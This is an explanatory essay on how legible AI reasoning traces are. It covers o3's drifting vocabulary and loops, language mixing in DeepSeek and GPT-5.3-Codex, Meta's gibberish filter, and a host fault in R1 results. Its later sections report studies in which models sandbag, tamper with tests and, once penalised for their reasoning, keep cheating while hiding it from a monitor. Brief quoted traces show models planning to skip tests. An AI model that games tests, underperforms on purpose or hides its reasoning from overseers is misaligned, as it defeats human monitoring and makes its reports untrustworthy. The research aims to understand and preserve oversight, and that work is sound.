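Such counts are inflated when a model gets stuck repeating a phrase. In one set of the study's traces of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), "marinade" occurs 114 times, 100 of them in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". A few repetitive traces can therefore make a word's average rate very high, so readers can't infer from the counts how many traces are hard to follow.

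The method also misses words whose meanings had changed. "Watchers" and "scoreboard" did not stand out as "overshadow" did, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to spot them. An outsider running the same word count on leaked traces would find the gibberish but could easily miss these words.

### What changed at each stage

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published on OpenAI's alignment blog in March, compared stages of o3's training. The researchers took checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from a period of capability training before any safety or alignment training, and ran them through five tests. In one, the model can falsify a treatment plant's logs, and in another it can claim to have finished an impossible coding task.

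The model rarely used the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" at the early checkpoints. It used them more as training went on, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the test's scenario. Schoen gives the example of "scoreboard", which might at first refer to part of the task and later to whatever will grade the model's answers. A language model classified each use as referring to something inside or outside the scenario.

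Part of this rise may reflect a change of subject, since the same checkpoints also reasoned more about oversight in general, and a model that thinks about graders more often will mention them more often. Calling possible observers "watchers" is also hardly a new meaning. One reader of 1a3orn's typology thought it was plain religious language, and another said that anyone writing down their thoughts would consider that somebody might read them. 1a3orn has called this sort of thing new jargon, but Schoen replied that the changes go further than giving a word a slightly more formal sense. The use of "Redwood" supports Schoen, since nothing in ordinary English would lead a writer to use a company-style name for evaluations in general. Schoen and Nitishinskaya chose the five tests for technical reasons, so the rates may not hold elsewhere, but the drift itself is fairly well established, and it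 happened during a stage with no known pressure on the trace.

Schoen originally thought that capability training had caused all of o3's degraded language. Then he got access to the earlier checkpoints and found that loops of repeated strings were much rarer in them. He now thinks that safety training directly caused the worst loops in the released model. This surprised him, because he had gathered from OpenAI's papers and statements that safety training had little effect on legibility.

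o3 already used the odd words before safety training. In the comments on *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen quotes part of a trace from before safety training, in which the model works out whether to fail a test on purpose. It contains the phrase "overshadow parted illusions" once, followed by an intelligible sentence about how ChatGPT would normally perform. nostalgebraist still finds these earlier traces much harder to read than those of any other company's model he has worked with. On this evidence, o3's strange vocabulary came from capability training, and safety training made the model repeat it excessively.

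The evidence about loops is weaker than the evidence about drift. It consists of Schoen's description and a handful of published traces, with no table of rates for each stage. It also covers only one model before and after a whole phase of training, so the effect of fine-tuning on traces can't be separated from the effects of everything else in that phase. Schoen says it doesn't prove that such fine-tuning necessarily damages legibility. But he had expected the opposite result, and nostalgebraist, who disagrees with him about most of this, accepts that reinforcement learning probably didn't cause the loops.

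Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution that messy reasoning worries him less than clean reasoning, because it suggests that nobody pushed very hard to make the trace look nice, or that if they did, they "didn't do a great job". OpenAI did fine-tune o3's traces to make the model safer, and they came out harder to read. Someone who saw only the loops in the released model's traces would have been wrong to conclude that OpenAI had left them alone. Even Schoen, who has read more raw reasoning than almost anyone, was wrong about the cause of the loops until he could compare checkpoints.

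So unreadable text doesn't show that developers left a trace alone. It is even weaker evidence that the trace is candid, because training could make a trace both harder to read and less forthcoming. In one of the five tests, the released o3 mentioned oversight far less than the late checkpoint did, and the researchers can't yet tell whether it had stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. But the pressure on o3 came from imitation, and no one has reported that a reward judge was involved, so the case doesn't show how a model's prose would change if a judge read its reasoning in training.

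### Whether the odd words do any work

If the odd words help o3 solve problems, a developer who wants readable traces has to give up some performance or penalize the words in training. If the words serve no purpose, a better training procedure could remove them without any judge reading the trace, and a clean trace from another company would be weaker evidence that a judge had read it in training.

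1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange tokens, some of which predict different effects from deleting the tokens. One is that the model has found a more efficient language. If so, deleting the tokens should badly hurt its performance, and their frequencies should roughly follow the Zipf-Mandelbrot law, a pattern in human languages where a few words are very common and frequency drops steeply after them.

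Another possibility is that the words are spandrels, a term from biology for a by-product that serves no purpose. Reinforcement learning rewards every token in a successful attempt, so a stray word that happens to follow good reasoning gets reinforced along with it. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins a few important games in red socks and keeps wearing them. If the words are spandrels, deleting them should do little or no harm.

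The spandrel account requires some luck. A useless stumble will appear in both failed and successful attempts, so under a method like DeepSeek's the updates should roughly cancel unless the stumble happens to correlate with success. That might happen if the model tends to stumble in long attempts and long attempts solve more problems. A habit could also spread by chance early in training and then persist.

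1a3orn's third suggestion is that nonsense helps the model get unstuck. A person who is stuck can go for a walk, but a language model has to keep producing tokens, and a hundred tokens of filler might break up a repetitive line of thought. The trace in which o3 writes that it is going insane and then steps back fits this idea. The checkpoints are evidence against it. If loops helped with hard problems, they should have become common during capability training, when the model was rewarded for solving such problems, but they became common only later. This timing also makes it harder to explain the loops as accidents of outcome rewards.

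Several people tried to learn more by putting the words into prompts. One forum user asked o3 for a new kind of sudoku and scattered "disclaim", "marinade", "illusions" and similar words through the request. o3's reasoning didn't mention them. When the user replaced them with other out-of-place words, such as "glitch" and "quantum", o3 remarked on the phrasing and treated it as a stylistic choice. The user suggested that o3's own odd words work like padding, shifting the network's internal state in some simple direction without meaning anything.

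A second user reran the version with "glitch" and got a much weaker result: o3 said only that it wanted few starting digits for a "glitchy feel". This user then tried near-synonyms of the odd words, such as "renounce" for "disclaim" and "sauce" for "marinade". o3 barely reacted to those either, apart from a confused remark about "renouncing references". The second user pointed out that a glitch-themed puzzle is more plausible than a disclaim-themed one, and that models learn to ignore junk in prompts. Both users were also reading summaries of o3's reasoning, which could have left out a comment on the strange words, and the experiment had too few runs to show much.

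The first user later doubted the padding theory because of the stock phrase containing "marinade", since padding shouldn't need to come in a fixed order. Another participant observed that o3 inflects some of the words and fits them into sentences, as when one instruction "overshadows" another. The first user answered that the network receives "overshadow" and "overshadows" as quite different tokens, so normal use of one needn't be much evidence about the other.

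nostalgebraist tried asking o3 directly. He gave it eight of its favourite words in a row and told it to think about them until it had worked them out. o3 counted letters, tried synonyms, took initials and looked for a cipher. Partway through, it fell into a loop and wrote the same 14-word phrase, made of those very words, 14 times. It then wrote "(lol)" and went on looking for a code, without noticing that it had just done the thing it was trying to explain.

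This suggests the words don't have meanings that o3 can state, but a model might use tokens in ways it cannot describe. Schoen objected that words in a prompt arrive through a different channel from words in a trace, so o3's failure to understand them in a prompt is weak evidence about how it uses them in a trace. That doesn't fully answer nostalgebraist, since o3 produced the loop and failed to recognise it in the same trace. nostalgebraist admits he isn't very convinced by his own evidence.

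Schoen and nostalgebraist are closer on this question than their exchanges suggest. Schoen is almost certain that identical repetitions of the words do nothing and certain that some other uses do something. He informally estimates that the words make sense about a third of the time. nostalgebraist agrees that deleting the words would probably disrupt the model, but he attributes them to a "janky" training process and doesn't think they show how capable models must reason. Jozdien takes a similar middle position in the discussion of 1a3orn's typology, suggesting that the words play no direct part in the reasoning but have become slightly useful, perhaps because each extra token gives the network another pass of computation.

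A human reader can delete "overshadow parted illusions" from the sandbagging trace and follow the reasoning just as well, but that doesn't show whether the model could do without the words. Testing this would require deleting them, letting the model continue from that point many times, and comparing the results. Jozdien warns that even this test would be hard to interpret, because a model deprived of tokens it normally writes might do worse simply because the situation is unfamiliar. Outsiders can't run the test on o3 anyway, because they can't edit its raw reasoning and OpenAI doesn't let them lower the probability of chosen words in its reasoning models. The obvious substitute would be gpt-oss-120b, but the anti-scheming researchers did not find the vocabulary there.

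### Whether the published excerpts mislead

In a spring 2026 debate on LessWrong, 1a3orn dismissed much of the evidence about o3, arguing that OpenAI and its partners publish only the oddest traces. 1a3orn guessed that these were roughly the strangest one in a thousand. Another participant cited word counts in reply. "Overshadow" is frequent across whole sets of traces, and "Redwood" appears up to 0.35 times per thousand reasoning tokens in the alignment tests. The participant also asked why OpenAI would embarrass itself by choosing such extreme examples for its own blog.

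1a3orn conceded that the words are very common, but objected that the excerpts were still selected and mostly came from scenarios about deception, where a stray "illusions" looks sinister. 1a3orn argued that the same word scattered through a simple maths problem might look like filler. Schoen replied that the study had nearly always printed randomly selected examples beside the hand-picked ones, and that the words were more frequent on science questions than on the alignment tests.

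The counts refute the one-in-a-thousand claim, but they don't measure how hard a typical trace is to follow. A trace can contain "Redwood" three times in ten thousand tokens and be perfectly clear otherwise. To judge typical difficulty, readers need whole traces chosen at random, and few are public. Selection also affects what a trace seems to mean. In the comments on *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen says the reasoning wanders so much that it is "compatible with many mutually exclusive stories" about why the model acted, which is why he and Nitishinskaya released several transcripts in full. A two-line excerpt usually supports only the story that the person quoting it had in mind.

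### The same words in GPT-5

METR's report on GPT-5 includes traces containing "marinade", "illusions" and "overshadow", which are also part of o3's dialect. Sharing these particular words makes it unlikely that GPT-5 arrived at the dialect independently, so the traces are not strong evidence that reinforcement learning leads there. Suppose 1,000 uncommon words would have served equally well, and each training run settles on ten at random. Two unrelated runs would share three or more about once in 12,000 tries.

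Inheritance is a much simpler explanation. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 on o3's traces, as 1a3orn suspects, or continued training o3 itself. Both models may also have started from the same pretrained network, which favored the same words. Outsiders don't know which of these happened, but under any of them GPT-5's "marinade" shares an origin with o3's and shouldn't count as a separate case.

The words also persisted into later models. METR read 81 transcripts with visible reasoning from two checkpoints of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model released in November 2025, and again found non-standard language. In one, the model writes that some solutions "may be invalid due to banned crates or code illusions" (crates are packages of code in the language Rust). METR saw limited evidence that such language was less common than in GPT-5, but the sample was too small for it to be confident. According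 to Schoen, "let's craft", o3's usual phrase when it starts writing an answer, has also lasted through several generations of models.

A model trained on another model's traces may not pick up its dialect. gpt-oss-120b lacks o3's odd words, though OpenAI may have trained it on traces from o3 or a related model. Schoen guesses that OpenAI filtered the words out at some point, but he calls this guess uninformed. If he is right, a developer can stop a dialect from passing to the next model, and may do so without telling anyone.

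Some of the later oddities can't come from o3's vocabulary. GPT-5 sometimes leaves a gap between quotation marks where a word should be, which o3 did not do, and GPT-5.3-Codex mixes non-Latin words into its English. These oddities are some additional evidence that OpenAI's training keeps producing strange text. But they come from one company's line of models, so they are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general than a similar drift at another developer would be.

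## Shorthand, mixed languages and garbled text

Models from other developers also write strange reasoning traces, with shorthand, words from a second language, and meaningless strings. DeepSeek and Meta have published enough about their training to explain some of this. The three features have different causes, although readers often call them all "illegible" reasoning. Most of the known causes don't involve a reward judge.

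### DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language

The best-documented case of language mixing is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, R1's predecessor. DeepSeek trained it from a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning, using 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers and the required layout. The model sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single trace. In the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek suggests that this happened because the pretraining text was mostly in those two languages.

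Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, instead identify reinforcement learning on checkable answers as the stage that leads to mixing. The two explanations are compatible because pretraining gives the model both languages, and a reward for correct answers doesn't penalize mixing them.

For R1, DeepSeek added a reward that does give it a reason. *DeepSeek-R1* defines it as a simple fraction:

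language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace

Suppose the question is in English and the trace reads "The total is 至少 twelve, 所以 the second guess fails." The two Chinese words mean "at least" and "so". Eight of the ten words are English, so the language reward is 0.8. DeepSeek adds this directly to the rest of the reward. If a correct answer earns 1, this attempt gets 1.8, while a correct attempt entirely in English gets 2.0 and a wrong one entirely in English gets 1.0. (The reward for layout is the same for all three, so it can be left out.)

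The effect on training depends on the other attempts at the same question. If all 16 are correct and half of them are mixed in this way, the average is 1.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1. The English attempts then get an advantage of +1 and the mixed ones −1, so the update depends only on language. If instead half the attempts are wrong, and half of both the correct and the wrong attempts are mixed, the correct English attempts get about +1.18 and the correct mixed ones about +0.78. Training still makes correct mixed attempts more likely, but less so than correct English ones.

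This rule puts training pressure on the trace without involving a reward judge, since a program can count the words without understanding them. "Overshadow" counts as English however o3 uses it, and a trace that contains a plan to cheat scores 1.0 if it is written in English. The rule therefore doesn't directly reward the model for hiding anything, and it doesn't prevent familiar words from changing meaning.

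DeepSeek reports that the reward caused a "slight degradation" in performance. It trained a seven-billion-parameter model related to R1 with and without the reward for about 5,000 steps. The model gradually mixed languages more without the reward, while its language use stayed stable with it. With the reward, maths scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower. R1 is much larger, so this test doesn't establish how much performance R1 lost.

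Li and colleagues found a larger drop in performance when they forced a model to stay in one language as it generated text. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems. The two results don't conflict, because forcing a model out of its usual habit is different from training it into a new one. They also trained a small classifier to predict whether a particular switch would help or hurt, and guiding the model with it raised accuracy by 2.92 points. They call mixing a "strategic reasoning behavior", but the gain from the classifier suggests that the model's switches were often badly timed.

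The language reward was one of several reasons that R1 kept to one language. To make R1's first fine-tuning examples, DeepSeek collected traces from R1-Zero, discarded those with the wrong answer or mixed languages, and used DeepSeek-V3 to translate the reasoning into the language of the question. It filtered out mixed-language traces again when it assembled about 600,000 reasoning examples for a later round of fine-tuning.

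The same preparation gave R1 some of its chatty manner. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek says it chose this style mainly because users find it more engaging, and warns that it could lead them to trust the model too much. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style, and a language model then rewrote many more in the same way. R1 learned the friendly "I" from these examples, though an outsider could easily mistake it for the influence of a reward judge. A judge did read R1's traces on some safety prompts late in training, but R1 already had the style by then.

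Other developers have used mechanical rules to control the language of reasoning. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two models trained to reason in Cantonese, using a reward that depends partly on the trace's language and script. The reward "can be checked mechanically without human labels or judges". Its language term multiplies the rest of the reward, whereas DeepSeek adds its language term to the reward for correctness. Under DeepSeek's sum, a correct answer reasoned entirely in the wrong language scores 1.0, the same as a wrong answer reasoned entirely in the right one. If DeepSeek multiplied the two terms instead, both answers would score zero, and only a correct answer reasoned entirely in the right language would get the full reward.

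Developers can also deliberately train a model to mix languages. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes models trained to reason mostly in English while keeping names, quotations and key terms in Korean. A larger "teacher" model, instructed to mix the languages this way, wrote the training examples. The trained models scored higher than versions trained to think only in English or only in Korean. An outsider therefore can't infer from mixed languages alone that nobody shaped a model's reasoning.

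### DeepSeek V3.2's notes

Traces can also keep mixing languages when the developer rewards using only one. DeepSeek trained V3.2, a successor to R1, with a language-consistency reward and a length penalty on reasoning tasks and agent tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). In 2026, 1a3orn found occasional Chinese in the model's otherwise English reasoning, such as 至少 ("at least") in the middle of a logic puzzle.

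The way the reward is calculated may explain why it allows this. If V3.2 uses R1's formula, one Chinese word in a 5,000-word trace lowers the reward by 0.0002. R1's training could magnify such a small difference because it divided each attempt's difference from the average reward by the standard deviation. Among 16 otherwise equal attempts, the one with the Chinese word would have an advantage of about −3.9. V3.2's method subtracts the average but doesn't divide, so the same attempt would get about −0.0002. Such a reward still discourages a trace that is half Chinese, but it has little effect on a stray word.

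1a3orn gave V3.2 puzzles about the order of events named after animals. These puzzles are a narrow kind of problem, but they are easy to generate, so the model has almost certainly not seen a particular one before. V3.2 wrote fairly complete sentences early in a trace, but later it dropped verbs, left out the spaces after commas and shortened the animals' names. Two crude measures confirmed the change. Forms of "to be" became rarer, and more punctuation marks had no space after them. An outsider who reads only the end of a long trace will therefore think the model terser than it is.

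1a3orn counted tokens and found that many of V3.2's abbreviations don't save any. This is evidence against the obvious explanation, that the length penalty taught V3.2 a compressed language, because a penalty on tokens should favour abbreviations that save them. "Dog" is one token but "Dg" is two, and "Fish" is one but "Fs" is two. "Cat" and "Ct" are one token each, as are "Bird" and "Bd". One passage of the model's shorthand took 92 tokens, but 89 with the full words restored.

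So these abbreviations save letters, which helps a person but not the model. 1a3orn concludes that V3.2 is imitating the way people write quick notes. A mistake in the model's Chinese also suggests this. In one trace it wrote 也不知到, which makes no sense and is clearly a slip for 也不知道, roughly "don't know either". The last characters of the two phrases are both pronounced *dào*. People usually type Chinese by spelling out the sound and picking a character from a list, so they can easily make this mistake. V3.2 doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from text that people typed.

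This is good evidence against the idea that V3.2 invented an efficient code, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the length penalty. Human notes are generally shorter than essays, mostly because they leave things out, even if some abbreviations waste tokens. A penalty could therefore have made V3.2 write in note form more often, and wasteful abbreviations like "Dg" would have come with that style. 1a3orn's token count also covers only one passage. Whatever pushed V3.2 towards shorthand, its "private dialect" is largely shorthand that people already use, so a person or model that can read someone else's notes can follow most of it.

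V3.2's training also shows that a technical choice can affect the language of a trace. Developers often generate text with top-p sampling, which discards the least likely candidates for each next token. DeepSeek used it to generate attempts in training. The training algorithm would normally still have considered the discarded candidates, so DeepSeek recorded which tokens the sampler had allowed and applied the same restriction during the update. The company found that this combination "effectively preserves language consistency". Two developers with the same rewards could therefore get different amounts of language mixing because their samplers differ.

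### The rise in GPT-5.3-Codex

The clearest figures on language mixing in a closed model come from the system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, a coding model released in February 2026. Apollo Research tested a near-final version and counted the reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts.

| Model | Non-Latin share of reasoning tokens | Per 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (a version called Robin Alpha) | 0.012% | 1.2 |
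| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 55 |

The share in GPT-5.3-Codex is about 34 times that in GPT-5 and 46 times that in GPT-5.2. Apollo reported that the foreign words often made sense in place of the English ones and were more common when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. The count misses Spanish and German, which use the Latin alphabet, so it may understate the mixing.

1a3orn described how mixing languages might lead to a private language. A model might begin by alternating between two languages as a bilingual person does, then switch more and more often until they merged into something only it could read. V3.2's "at least" and the sensible substitutions in GPT-5.3-Codex have not gone that far, and a monitor that reads both languages could still follow them. The words that appear in loops are more worrying, though the loops themselves are the larger problem.

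The jump could have come from a dropped language rule, a different sampler, more multilingual data, or more reinforcement learning on long coding tasks, and the figures fit all of these. Most of these changes would have nothing to do with whether a judge read the reasoning, so the jump doesn't establish that OpenAI changed how it trains on traces. The figures also leave out GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous coding model, so the rise may have begun before GPT-5.3-Codex. They do suggest that OpenAI wasn't enforcing a single language very strictly at the end of training.

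### How training can reward gibberish

Garbled text, unlike mixed languages, has no meaning a reader can recover. Meta's report on its Code World Model, *CWM* (2025), describes how outcome rewards can encourage garbled text. Meta trained this open-weight model on mathematics and programming, including long tasks repairing software over up to 128 turns. Programs checked the results, and no judge scored the reasoning.

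Gibberish declined early in training but sometimes rose again later, especially on the software repair tasks. If a model writes 40 sensible steps, ten garbled lines and a working repair, the training update makes the garbled lines more likely along with everything else.

Meta responded by discarding any attempt that contained a token both rare and unlikely. A token counted as rare if it was in roughly the least common fifth of the model's 128,256-token vocabulary, and as unlikely if the model had given it a probability below about one in a million. That is less than a seventh of the probability it would have in a random pick from the whole vocabulary. Meta says the filter kept gibberish from increasing.

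CWM is therefore evidence for both sides of the dispute about polish. Outcome rewards reinforced unreadable text, as Schoen would expect, but a simple mechanical filter stopped it without any judge of style, as 1a3orn and nostalgebraist would expect. An outsider who reads a clean CWM trace is seeing the result of that filter, not of a reward judge. The filter would miss o3's loops, because a model caught in a loop gives the next repetition a high probability, and it would also miss common words used with new meanings.

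Sampling can also produce incoherent text. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. In the second round of R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek lowered it from 1 to 0.7 after finding that higher values made the text incoherent at that stage. Anyone who runs an open-weight model also has to choose a temperature, and a poor choice can make a well-trained model write badly.

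### The R1 result that depended on the host

nostalgebraist doubted Jozdien's finding that R1's traces were often garbled, because he had used R1 heavily and found its reasoning long but fluent. The samples in the paper reminded him of what he calls "token soup", a jumble that looks almost as if someone had drawn tokens at random from the vocabulary. One began "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts" and went on to give an answer to a chemistry question. He had seen such text before from badly configured copies of R1, in final answers as well as in traces.

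Few outsiders can run a model as large as R1, so most send their prompts to a hosting company, often through OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of several hosts. The hosts all start from the same published weights, but each uses its own software and settings. Jozdien's requests went to the host Targon. By the time nostalgebraist repeated the experiment, OpenRouter offered only Novita and Azure for R1. He tried both, but Azure often returned an empty answer, apparently because the model reached its length limit while still reasoning. He then reran the experiment with Novita alone.

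*R1 CoT illegibility revisited* kept everything else the same. It used Jozdien's code and the same 100 hard science questions from GPQA Diamond, without their multiple-choice options. R1 answered each question three times, and GPT-4o graded the reasoning traces for illegibility, with higher scores for text that was harder to read.

| | Targon (Jozdien) | Novita (nostalgebraist) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
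| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5. Jozdien's paper put the share of highly illegible traces higher, at 29.4%, but nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce that figure from the published data. The difference doesn't affect the comparison.

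Jozdien had earlier suspected that hosts with clean traces were running a degraded version of R1. Many hosts store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, and Jozdien recalled that OpenRouter labelled the hosts with clean traces as doing so. But as far as nostalgebraist could tell, Targon and Novita both used the same eight-bit format, so precision alone doesn't explain the difference between their traces.

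The accuracy figures are the best evidence about which copy was faulty. If Novita had been running a damaged R1 that happened to write clearly, it should have done worse on the questions. With about 300 answers from each host, the rise in fully correct answers is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The fall in wrong answers is about three standard errors, which is much less likely to be chance.

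The gap in error rates was widest on questions where the original traces were least legible. On questions whose three Targon traces averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. This comparison somewhat favors Novita because it selects questions on which Targon did badly, which may have been partly chance. The overall figures don't have this problem. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so nobody can compare either host with an official copy, and nobody has identified what Targon was doing wrong.

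A second replication attempt reached a similar result. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports running the original code on R1 and finding no garbled traces. GPT-4o, the grader, gave the old traces much the same scores on a second grading, so a change in the grader couldn't explain the difference. The worst new trace, with a score of 5, was a long chemistry solution in ordinary English with repeated second-guessing.

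That post also found faults in the measure. Different grading models disagreed about the same traces, and GPT-4o gave worse scores to traces that switched languages coherently or in which R1 was merely confused. A monitor can still understand confused reasoning. An average illegibility score can therefore combine the Chinese for "at least", a muddled calculation and nonsense, which have different implications for training.

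Jozdien found it "pretty convincing" that bad hosting had distorted the results, and regretted relying on OpenRouter's labels instead of testing each host's performance. Other readers had complained that the grader marked down reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. Jozdien thought this was a smaller problem.

Jozdien still defends the paper's evidence that models get some use out of illegible reasoning. The paper found that Alibaba's QwQ became less accurate when its trace was cut off where it turned illegible. Jozdien thinks the QwQ results depend less on the host, but isn't confident of that. In another test, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, the paper found little overall relation between legibility and correctness, although legible attempts were more often correct on some questions and less often correct on others.

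Jozdien also objected to one of nostalgebraist's inferences, arguing that illegible text can help a model compared with no further reasoning, even if clear text would have helped more. nostalgebraist agreed and said he had meant only the comparison with clear text. He suspects that Targon's gibberish was no better than stopping early, but he hasn't tested this.

The correction about R1 doesn't affect the evidence about R1-Zero, because DeepSeek observed that model's language mixing and poor readability in its own training, where a third-party host could not have caused them. But other impressions of R1 need rechecking. In the discussion of 1a3orn's typology, for example, one user recalled that the original R1 became incoherent when it was "distressed". That might be a real habit of the model or an effect of the host's setup, and a user who doesn't know the setup can't tell which.

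### What to check before blaming training

A hosting fault can look just like damage from reinforcement learning, and it is much easier to rule out. An outsider who finds strange text in an open-weight model's traces should first do the following:

1. Run a standard benchmark through the same host and compare the score with the developer's. The questions must be in the standard form, which Jozdien's were not, since they lacked the multiple-choice options.
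2. Send the same prompts to a second host, and make sure that the router doesn't switch hosts between requests.
3. Record the precision, temperature, top-p setting and length limit, and use the developer's recommended values. Empty answers usually mean that the limit is too low.
4. Read the final answers. If they contain the same token soup as the traces, the host is a likelier cause than anything that happened to the reasoning in training.
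5. Read the worst-scoring traces from beginning to end, and count foreign words, shorthand, confusion and nonsense separately. A second grading model helps, but someone who knows the languages involved should check what it flags.

Outsiders can't run most of these checks on GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI doesn't release its weights or show its raw traces. Apollo tested a version that OpenAI supplied, so a careless third-party host probably didn't cause the foreign words. Outsiders would find it harder to rule out a fault in OpenAI's own set-up.

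## How often a model admits misbehaviour in its reasoning

Wording is a weak guide to exposure because so many other things affect it. What a trace admits ought to be a better one, since a reward judge that can read a plan to cheat has an obvious reason to mark the attempt down. An outsider might therefore ignore a model's grammar and look at how often it owns up. The quantity to measure is the admission rate:

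admission rate = misbehaving episodes whose trace states the misbehaviour ÷ all misbehaving episodes

Suppose someone searches 1,000 episodes and finds five in which the model admits cheating in its reasoning. If the model cheated only in those five, its admission rate is 100%. If it cheated in 250, the rate is 2%. If the number of admissions drops from 50 to five between two versions of a model, the newer version may cheat less often or may just admit it less often.

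Researchers therefore have to find the misbehaviour without relying on the trace. They usually set a task that no honest attempt can pass, or check afterwards whether the model tampered with the tests. Even then, a well-behaved model cheats too rarely for its admission rate to be estimated precisely. If a model cheats five times and admits it every time, its true admission rate could still be as low as 48%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

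### Penalising bad thoughts

The main evidence that exposing reasoning to a reward judge lowers the admission rate comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a study by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues that OpenAI published in March 2025. The researchers first monitored a frontier model while it trained on programming tasks. The model discovered two cheats that worked on almost every task. One exited the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the tests skip. Both were easy to find with a text search of the code, so the researchers could count the cases of cheating and use that count as the denominator of the admission rate.

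When asked to look for cheating, GPT-4o, an older and weaker model than the one it was monitoring, caught 95% of these episodes if it could read the reasoning along with the code and tool calls, but only 60% if it saw just the code and tool calls. For the early exit alone, the figures were 93% and 40%. Nobody had penalised the monitored model for its thoughts, and it mostly wrote down what it was doing.

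The experiment on exposure used a less advanced model, which had to repair a small codebase so that some failing tests would pass. The prompt prohibited editing the tests, but the model could still edit them. Baker and colleagues counted an episode as cheating if the final code passed every test but failed at least one after they had undone the model's changes to the tests. This definition misses other cheats, such as writing the expected results into the program. GPT-4o now read only the reasoning, so its recall (the share of cheating episodes it flagged) was close to an admission rate as defined here.

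When the researchers rewarded the model only for passing the tests, it cheated more and more. By halfway through training, GPT-4o caught nearly all of the cheating. The researchers then trained the model again, rewarding an attempt only if it passed the tests and GPT-4o did not flag its reasoning. This made GPT-4o a reward judge with full access to the trace. The model cheated less and found more honest solutions, but it still cheated fairly often, and GPT-4o's recall fell to nearly zero. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that penalising bad thoughts "doesn't stop the majority of misbehavior".

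The concealment took time to appear. Baker and colleagues also let each model try a task up to 32 times, until GPT-4o accepted an attempt. Early in training, the model under pressure gave more honest solutions than the other model and no more cheats. About a quarter of the way through training, the share of accepted attempts that were cheats began to rise quickly for the model under pressure, while it stayed low for the other model. A little exposure therefore improved the model's conduct without obviously making it less candid. This matters to developers who accidentally exposed only a small share of their training.

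OpenAI's summary shows a trace from each model. The model trained without the penalty writes that "To skip all tests" it can define a certain function, and then defines it. The model trained with the penalty discusses at length where the program increases a counter, and then replaces the test's check with a statement that does nothing. The last line of its trace proposes fixing the code "or test adapted to behavior", which could generously be read as a partial admission.

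The second trace is choppy, and one line begins "Depurate differently", perhaps from the Spanish *depurar*, to debug. A judge read this model's reasoning throughout the penalised training, checking for cheating and not for style. In this single example, the model's prose is rougher than that of the model whose reasoning no judge had read, so an outsider who took good prose as a sign of exposure would have picked the wrong model.

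The cheats in this experiment were simple enough for the model to carry out without planning them in writing. Baker and colleagues think that more complicated cheats may be harder to hide, since the model may need to reason about them explicitly. The pressure was also far stronger than in the known accidents, because an attempt lost its reward if the judge flagged it even once.

Later work has complicated the inference in both directions. Anwar and colleagues rewarded traces for being easier to monitor, and recall on a set of short Python problems rose from 1.4% to 37.4% (± about 7 points). Recall was still 35.6% after they removed copied text from the traces. Training that rewards informative reasoning can therefore raise the admission rate.

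A model can also have a very low admission rate after outcome-based training. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, but mentioned this in fewer than 2% of their traces. Outcome-only training had given a rate near 100% in Baker and colleagues' comparison, plausibly because getting round a test suite takes several steps, while copying a hinted answer takes no planning. An outsider can't assume from a low rate that a judge once read the model's reasoning.

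### Penalising only the answer

The main confounder is spillover, in which penalising a model's final output can also change its reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* penalised only the final output of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and never scored its reasoning.

In one setting, the model read which objects had set off a detector and predicted whether a new object would. It then gave its answer with a short explanation, and lost reward each time the explanation used the word "detector", up to a limit. The word also became much rarer in the reasoning trace, and disappeared from it in some runs. The task involved no misbehaviour to admit, but the result showed that penalising a word in the answer can also remove it from the trace.

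In the other setting, the model had to find the size of the largest island in a grid of zeros and ones and submit the number to a checking program. The researchers had added a random amount to the stored answer, so the correct number would always fail. The model could pass only by running commands on the computer to read the stored answer or alter the checker. Every pass was therefore a cheat, so the number of passes could serve as the denominator for the admission rate.

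The researchers first penalised the phrase "ground truth", the checker's name for the stored answer, in the model's output. The phrase almost vanished from the traces too, and the model passed as often as before. One of the researchers told a reader that the model typically wrote "answer" instead, so it isn't clear that the model had become less candid.

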